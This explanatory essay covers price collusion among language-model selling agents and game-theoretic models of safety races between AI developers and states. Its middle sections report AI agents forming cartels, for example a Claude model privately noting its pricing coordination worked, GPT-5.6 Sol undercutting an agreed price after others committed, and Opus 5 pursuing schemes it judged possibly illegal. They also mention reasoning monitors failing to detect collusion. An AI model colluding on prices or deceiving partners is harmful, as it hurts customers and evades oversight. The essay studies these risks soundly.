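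No customer in these tests received a product, left a rating or came back to the same seller, so models faced no penalty for lying. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications. Their experiment is best read as a test of competition without trust feedback, and its results are a reason to add such feedback.

### Why a price cartel resembles honest trade

Suppose two sellers offer similar drinks that cost them $1 each. There are 100 potential customers, and a seller that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells

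100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

drinks per round, where the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. This is the market that Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used to test rules against collusion. If each seller looks only to the current round, both charge $1.47. A single owner of both would charge $1.93. The profits and losses below are calculated from the formula and don't appear in Garra's paper.

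| Prices | Sellers' profits | Customers' loss compared with $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both $1.47 | $22.29 each | $0 |
| Both $1.93 | $33.75 each | $38.81 |
| One $1.66, the other $1.93 | $41.17 and $20.08 | $25.82 |

The sellers face the same kind of choice as the agents swapping parts. A seller that undercuts a rival charging $1.93 gains an extra $7.42 once, but loses $11.46 in every later round if a permanent price war follows. Keeping prices high is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least 0.39, a lower threshold than the 0.5 needed for honest swaps. To keep prices high, the sellers need to remember earlier prices, know who cut them and be able to punish that seller. A platform that gives agents these abilities to support honest trade also makes it possible to sustain a cartel.

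The customers make the difference. They lose $38.81 per round, while the two sellers together gain only $22.91.

If the sellers could rate each other, the one that dropped to $1.66 would get a bad rating for a price cut that saved customers $13. A benchmark could also wrongly penalize price cuts that help customers. In CoopEval's Traveler's Dilemma, full cooperation means two sellers keep their prices at the top of the range, and the game doesn't include the customers.

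### Pricing agents that never discuss prices

Sellers can reach high prices without any agreement. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that two sellers using Q-learning could learn to keep prices high by punishing each other's price cuts, though only after long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 agents also kept prices high in the same kind of market, without special training. Each agent saw its own sales and the last 100 rounds of prices, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The agents couldn't communicate, and they were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

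Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. When the instructions stressed profit, total profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that lower prices increase sales. Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war was keeping prices up. They reset finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agent then charged more. In the latest version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

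The effect varies in strength. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76% of runs with the profit-focused instructions ended above the competitive price, but with the other instructions the average price was below it. Collusion is harder with more sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two sellers running on a small DeepSeek model took 195 rounds on average to settle into collusion and four took 542, while five did not do so within 1,000 rounds. Collusion also seems harder when the agents differ from one another, according to work by Keppo and colleagues cited in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026).

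What agents can see probably also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer, which usually leads ordinary learning algorithms to price near cost. Language-model agents that saw the raw record of recent rounds, including their rival's prices, and set a new price each round could keep prices high. Competition between agents that updated less often, from summaries of their own profits, pushed prices down. The two kinds of agent also differed in how they set prices, so the comparison can't prove that hiding rivals' prices would be enough to lower them.

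A small pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested memory more directly. Two GPT-6-Luna sellers colluded in three of five markets, and each of those three then ran for ten more rounds. Both prices remained in the collusive range in all 30 rounds when both sellers stayed, in 9 when a fresh agent replaced one seller, and in 1 when fresh agents replaced both. Customers gained nothing from the replacements, because the newcomers opened with prices above the monopoly level.

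In a second pilot, with five sellers, agents whose memory had been wiped read the public record of trades and kept trading at the old price. A public record can evidently preserve a price even after agents lose their memory, though the price was well above the competitive level in only one of those sessions.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Some agents discuss prices with their rivals. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, several models each run a simulated vending machine at the same location and try to make as much money as possible. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted privately that "my pricing coordination worked".

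Later models have varied in how much they collude. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors did, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 faced Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, it was the only model to start a price-fixing scheme. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

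Agents that agree to fix prices may break the agreement. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a contest in which all the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs. The model also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar schemes anyway.

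These episodes come from a small number of runs, so they can't show how often such models would collude in a real market. But they do show how trust feedback could hurt customers. A public list of broken truces would help agents that want to form a cartel find partners that keep their promises.

### Testing rules against collusion

Garra tried three remedies on the DeepSeek sellers. The first warned them in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted damages from a seller's profits, and the damages increased with how far and how long prices stayed above the competitive level. The third added a seller that picked random prices around $1.47. The results below come from seven runs of each version with the profit-focused instructions. On the collusion index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

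| Rule | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 0.24 |
| Damages | $1.51 | 0.08 |
| Extra seller | $1.33 | −0.37 |

The damages worked even though Garra never told the agents about them, and the agents' notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed a penalty. But the simulated regulator knew the exact competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate. Adding a seller had the largest effect, partly because any new competitor takes customers from the others. This is a reason to avoid trust systems that put newcomers at a disadvantage, since keeping out new sellers also protects a cartel.

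Sellers can also collude by dividing up products instead of fixing prices, as language-model firms did without being told to in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). *Institutional AI* (2026) found less market division when a system enforced public rules during the game, with a log that nobody could alter, than when there were no rules or only a ban in the prompt. Together with Garra's weak result for warnings and Opus 5's remark about the Sherman Act, this suggests that telling agents not to collude does little unless somebody acts on violations.

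A ban on agreements doesn't cover sellers like those in Fish's experiment, which never made one. Regulators could look for sellers that keep passing up profitable price cuts. In the two-drinks example, a seller charging $1.93 gives up $7.42 in profit every round, while one charging $1.47 gives up nothing. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* lists two studies that use this kind of measure, called regret, to audit for collusion. It also lists a study in which monitoring the agents' written reasoning failed to detect the collusion.

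Customers could also contribute to the trust score, so that the seller charging $1.66 would earn praise for its price. They can judge broken promises and faulty products well, but they are less able to recognise a cartel, because when every seller charges $1.93 they have no cheaper offer for comparison. A regulator with access to costs and sales could supply the missing information, but this would give one body a great deal of influence over who gets to trade.

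Tewolde argues that evaluations should identify who benefits from cooperation and who loses. In the drinks example, the cartel is worth $22.91 per round if only the sellers are counted, but it loses $15.90 if customers are included. Tewolde also proposes "mechanism cards", based on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. A card would list the infrastructure a cooperation mechanism needs, its theoretical guarantees, the version tested, how well it worked and any safety failures.

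Such a card would help a platform choose between a registry and a contract system. But the card can list only failures that somebody has looked for, so one based on games without customers would contain no information about cartels.

### Honest agents that get shut out

Trust scores can also harm honest agents and the people they work for. Suppose a platform suspends any seller that draws complaints from more than 7.5% of its buyers, the tolerance in Yang and colleagues' penalty, and each buyer has a 5% chance of complaining about an honest seller by mistake. An honest seller with ten buyers then has a 40% chance of being suspended, because one complaint is enough, while a seller with 1,000 buyers has less than a 0.1% chance.

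More data protects sellers from bad luck but not from bias. Suppose buyers complain twice as often about some honest sellers, perhaps because the buyers' agents misread listings translated from another language. A small seller might still avoid suspension, but one with 1,000 buyers would almost certainly be suspended, on what looked like solid evidence.

A suspended seller can't win back its reputation, because it has no customers to satisfy. On an open registry such as ERC-8004, members of a cartel could cause such a suspension by filing false reports against a seller that undercuts them.

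Identity checks can exclude people before their agents have done anything. If regulators outlawed deals with unregistered agents, a measure *Virtual Agent Economies* considers, anyone unable to supply the accepted documents would lose access to the market.

Platforms could require proof of purchase with every complaint, wait for more evidence before suspending small sellers, let old complaints expire, and allow suspended sellers to trade again if they pay a deposit. Most of these measures would help some cheats too, so a platform has to decide how many honest sellers it is willing to lose for each cheat it stops. Yang and colleagues measured the sales that honest sellers lost in their simulation. The research on ERC-8004 counts suspicious reviewers but not honest agents turned away, so it doesn't show how common unfair exclusion is in practice.

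## Competition between AI developers

Trust feedback can slow a race between AI developers only if rivals, customers or a government treat a company better for delaying a release to finish its safety tests. Most of the evidence on whether this can happen comes from mathematical models, because only a few companies and states are in the race and nobody can rerun it.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

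*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-off race to build AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, a team's capability affects its chance of winning more than its safety level does.

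A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
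|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every case, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. When they know everyone's, the leader can calculate exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. At full enmity (e = 1), its safety level equals its lead, so a team that is ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is between 60% and 67% whatever the teams know.

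This result may not apply to trust feedback, because the dangerous information in this model is about capability, while trust feedback records conduct. The teams also choose their safety levels only once, so none of them can reward or punish another for an earlier choice. In practice, a record of safety work should reveal as little as possible about progress, which is difficult because an inspector who tests how dangerous an AI system is also learns how capable it is.

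Openness may still be worth the risk if it makes rivals less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, and in their model lower enmity always reduces the danger. When two teams with µ = 2 are at full enmity and know only their own capabilities, the risk is 33%. Revealing everything to each other raises it to 42% if their enmity doesn't change, but lowers it to 23% if the openness halves their enmity.

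### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race with many steps. Developers earn a small benefit at each step and a large prize at the end. Safe developers pay an extra cost and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers move at a higher speed, s, but have a probability p of a disaster that wipes out their earnings. A third type, the conditional developer, starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, as in tit-for-tat.

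In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way. Two unsafe developers reach the prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Developers are therefore better off if all of them are safe when

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if the risk is higher still:

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 comes from how developers split the prize. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Against an even mix of rivals, an unsafe developer therefore wins three times as much on average as a safe one, before accounting for speed and risk.

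If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, all developers would be better off racing safely, but they end up racing unsafely. Conditional developers don't change either threshold, presumably because a developer that discovers its rival's first unsafe step is already behind, and no later income can make up for losing the prize.

In a long race, the income from each step matters more than the prize, and both safe and conditional developers do better than unsafe ones. Conditional developers do better than unconditionally safe ones when a regulator is unlikely to catch unsafe work, and worse when it is likely to. This is the closest these race models come to showing that trust feedback works, but it depends on the generous assumption that conditional developers always know what their rival did in the previous step.

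The first threshold depends on Han and colleagues' measure of welfare, which is the developers' average payoff. By this measure, a short race with a 30% chance of disaster counts as better for everyone if it is unsafe and 50% faster. They report that the results hold when a disaster also hurts the other developers, but members of the public who would suffer from one might set the threshold much lower.

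Real competition between AI developers may have no final prize, yet *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models focus largely on arms races and winner-takes-all contests. Shared safety benchmarks, joint testing or an agreement to spread extraordinary profits widely could all make AI development less like such a contest.

### How closely a rival has to respond

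In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, asked when a company would choose caution if it expected others to react. They didn't put numbers on the payoffs, but we can use those from the parts swap if "delivering" now means that a company completes its safety work.

Let p be the probability that a rival answers caution with caution, and q the probability that it answers corner-cutting with corner-cutting. A cautious company earns 2 if its rival is cautious too and 0 if it isn't, or 2p on average. A company that cuts corners earns 1 if its rival does the same and 3 if it doesn't, or 3 − 2q on average. Caution therefore pays when

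p + q > 1.5.

Trust helps satisfy this condition only if the company trusts its rival to respond to the company's own choice. Whenever the rival's choice doesn't depend on the company's, p + q is exactly 1 and cutting corners earns 1 more. For example, if the rival's good character makes it cautious whatever anyone else does, p is 1 and q is 0, and cutting corners earns 3 instead of 2.

The rival must also be able to tell caution from corner-cutting. If it always rewards caution, it must detect and respond to more than half of all corner-cutting. If it mistakes caution for corner-cutting a fifth of the time, it must detect and respond to more than 70% of it.

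Askell and colleagues list four other factors that make cooperation easier, all of which change the payoffs. The table shows what happens when each payoff improves by half a unit. For simplicity, p and q are equal, so the last column shows how often the rival has to match the company's choice.

| Change | New payoff | Rival must match more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% of the time |
| Mutual caution is more valuable | 2.5 instead of 2 | 67% |
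| Mutual corner-cutting is more harmful | 0.5 instead of 1 | 67% |
| Being the only cautious company costs less | 0.5 instead of 0 | 71% |
| Being the only one to cut corners gains less | 2.5 instead of 3 | 71% |
| All four | – | 50% |

With all four changes, caution is the better choice for a company if its rival is even slightly more likely than not to match what it chooses. Fines and liability for accidents reduce the gain from cutting corners. Better evidence about the dangers can make companies expect more harm from an unsafe race, even if the technology has not changed.

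Companies could also open up in small steps, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any one step. Askell and colleagues expect that a company that visibly trusts its rival more will tend to be trusted more in return, and that one that visibly trusts its rival less will tend to be trusted less. They acknowledge that their two options, cooperate and defect, are too simple, because companies can invest in safety to any degree and a vague agreement leaves it unclear what counts as breaking it.

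### Why the platform results carry over poorly

A buyer on a platform can punish a dishonest seller by switching to another one, usually easily, but a developer can't do this when a rival cuts corners on safety. Its main way to retaliate is to cut corners too, which makes a disaster more likely for everyone, including itself. The rival might reasonably doubt that it would carry out this threat, and the public might prefer that it didn't.

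A final winner would also weaken the threat, as a known last round does. Nobody knows in advance which AI model will settle the race, or whether any will, and that uncertainty helps, though perhaps not enough. By the earlier calculation, developers that count 90% of a rival's gain as their own loss need about a 97% chance of another round to keep cooperating. Even a 5% chance that the next model will be decisive would be too high.

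Conduct is also hard to verify. Companies have trouble judging even their own models. Explaining a change to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the capability levels it had set in advance were far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. If a company can't be sure that its own model has reached a capability level, its rivals will struggle to tell whether it has broken a promise about what to do at that level.

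Finally, reputation is less useful among a few rivals that already know one another. Four or five developers need reliable inspection of each other's work much more than a way to share information about who can be trusted.

### What could make restraint pay

Developers compete with each other repeatedly. Askell and colleagues suggest that the race may have no finish line, in which case companies would keep competing to stay ahead and their conduct would continue to matter. Being first isn't always best, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. But Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could make the race more like a single round.

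Shared inspectors could help with verification. In the American nuclear power industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice among companies that might otherwise cut costs. Askell and colleagues describe it as generally more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. They suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful penalties.

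*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a later model in which penalties are also central and developers can promise to be safe. The promise takes effect only if both rivals make it. If a developer then breaks it, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that never promised can take risks without punishment.

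This arrangement produced good outcomes in all the short races they studied, again judged by the developers' payoffs. It improved safety more than punishment alone in races where developers get stuck in an unsafe outcome, and it didn't reduce risk-taking where that is beneficial in the model, so a regulator wouldn't need to know in advance which kind of race it faced.

Cooperation depends mostly on the penalty, which may be the hardest part of the model to reproduce in practice. A company has few lawful ways to slow a rival down, and in the model, a developer that penalizes a rival usually slows itself too. Some developers therefore keep their own promises but leave the punishing to others, like the second-order free riders in the donation game. An outside institution that can detect broken promises avoids this problem.

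However, an institution may neglect its job. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova et al., 2024) models users, developers and regulators who all pursue their own interests. Safe development costs developers more and is profitable only if enough users adopt AI and enough regulators punish unsafe work. Proper enforcement costs regulators money and, in the basic model, earns them nothing, so they always do better by neglecting it, however severe the penalties for developers.

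A record of the regulators' conduct can change this. In one version of the model, users adopt an AI system only if its regulator has a good reputation, and regulators receive funding only when users adopt. If nearly all developers comply, enforcement is worthwhile when

funding × share of users who adopt on this condition > cost of enforcement.

If funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 1, more than a quarter of users must be willing to adopt on those terms. Here the trust feedback applies to regulators, so users have to judge the regulators but don't have to inspect the AI systems themselves. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who inform users and also act in their own interest.

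Users can also trust too much. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users who trust a developer monitor it less. This saves them effort, but developers respond by shifting more risk onto them unless monitoring still takes little effort. Neither model includes a direct race between developers, so they show how trust could reward safe products but not whether it would slow a developer that expected to win outright.

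The strongest reason for rivals to cooperate is to avoid a loss they would all suffer. If companies could cause a catastrophe by all cutting corners, the race between them is far from zero-sum, even if they dislike each other. But the danger affects developers' choices only if they believe in it, and the ambiguous tests that Anthropic describes make it easy to disagree about it.

### Two states and a shrinking window

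Governments face the same problem with less help, because no regulator stands above them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race between two states as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each values

its own capability − ψ × its rival's capability.

The rivalry coefficient, ψ, has the same role as λ in the earlier calculation, and at ψ = 1 the contest is zero-sum. For any ψ above zero, a state that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage. As written, the formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both states, so it leaves out their joint gain from a safer race. It can explain why states would keep racing, but not how much a shared danger might change their decisions.

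*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models when two rival states could keep a mutual pause, in which both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Each state can secretly resume, and each pays to monitor the other. If one catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its own programme. In this model, a pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either state gains from cooperating.

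What makes this difficult is that computing power keeps growing during the pause. A state that cheats later can advance faster, so the other has less time to notice and respond. In Gan's main example, one state is six months behind. At the start it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, partly because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. By month 24 it would need only 5.74. Deterrence becomes too expensive once this window falls below 6.89 months:

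| Conditions | How long both states can keep the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both commit to safety research and verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not possible from the start |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause of five years, longer than any of these. Gan stresses that the numbers are illustrative, and several come from that group's own scenario. Whatever the exact numbers, an agreement that both states can manage to police today may become too burdensome later, even if neither has cheated.

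His estimates of monitoring costs may also be too low, because they count only resources and leave out the risk that inspectors learn things a state wants to keep secret. The model by Armstrong and colleagues also gives reason for caution about this risk. Racing by both states also remains an equilibrium throughout, as universal defection does under trust feedback.

### Language models playing AI companies

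One recent proof of concept used language models to simulate the race between AI developers. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each played its own developer. They competed for computing power, money and influence over three simulated years, and could send one another short messages. Runs with messages scored higher on a measure of general prosperity than runs without them.

This is weak evidence that communication would help real companies. The players were always truthful about their actions, so they didn't need to verify each other's claims. Three turns are too few to show whether cooperation lasts, and the designers haven't yet analysed the runs statistically. Models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families also both played the game and judged the results.

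The scoring also affected the outcome. Players acquired more resources when the designers gave resources more weight, and showed more restraint when the designers gave good conduct more weight. These results show that the models respond to the scores they are given, but they are little evidence of how investors, customers and governments score real companies. A language model told to play Anthropic or OpenAI doesn't have shareholders, and it may just be imitating what people have written about those companies.

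### A promise changed and a letter signed

Events in 2026 provide better evidence about real developers, although each is a single case with many possible causes. Anthropic's earlier safety policy set safeguards for each level of capability. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy also included a commitment to pause. The company promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did.

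In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that approach. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow those recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

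The argument is plausible, and it suits the company making it. It gets some support from Gan's model, in which certain domestic speed limits reduce the leading country's risk but raise global risk if its rival keeps racing. However, a leader in the model also has some room to pause before a rival catches up, so the model doesn't imply that stopping unilaterally is always futile.

In terms of the race models, Anthropic moved part of its policy from unconditional safety towards conditional safety. That could make cooperation more stable, because rivals gain less by exploiting a company that responds to their actions. But a tit-for-tat player begins by cooperating, while the strictest part of the new policy applies only once there is evidence that others are cooperating. If every developer adopted the same rule, each could wait for the others indefinitely. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible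 Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

The episode is a warning about voluntary promises. According to the policy, no developer had yet paused while others moved ahead, so Anthropic changed its promise before competition had tested it in that way. The risk of losing trust wasn't enough to prevent the change.

The earlier promise may still have influenced others. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that the principles behind such frameworks informed later laws. This suggests that developers can copy one another's safeguards as well as their shortcuts, although the account is Anthropic's own, and customers or governments might have pushed its rivals in the same direction anyway.

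Anthropic has also committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and grading itself against public goals. Independent experts will review the reports in certain circumstances, but the company said in February that its models didn't yet require this. Regular reports could give rivals and regulators something to respond to. Self-assigned grades are much weaker evidence than an inspector's findings, for the same reason that ERC-8004 doesn't let owners rate their own agents.

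In late July, employees of several leading developers signed a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first 1,134 signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. The number soon passed 1,200. According to Fortune (2026), the signers say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

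The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, so signing was easy and no company can break a promise by ignoring it. Its value lies in showing competitors that they share a concern. Askell and colleagues consider such common knowledge important for starting cooperation, because a company that thinks it is alone in worrying has little reason to hold back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the companies increasingly agree that they may need to slow down, but none can risk doing it alone.

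The letter's request also fits the p + q condition. Companies that already want to cooperate still need to be able to see whether others are cooperating, and to respond without making the race more dangerous.

Governments can slow developers without waiting for trust to build. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities. But no government has that power over companies in a rival state, which is why the signers asked for an international effort.
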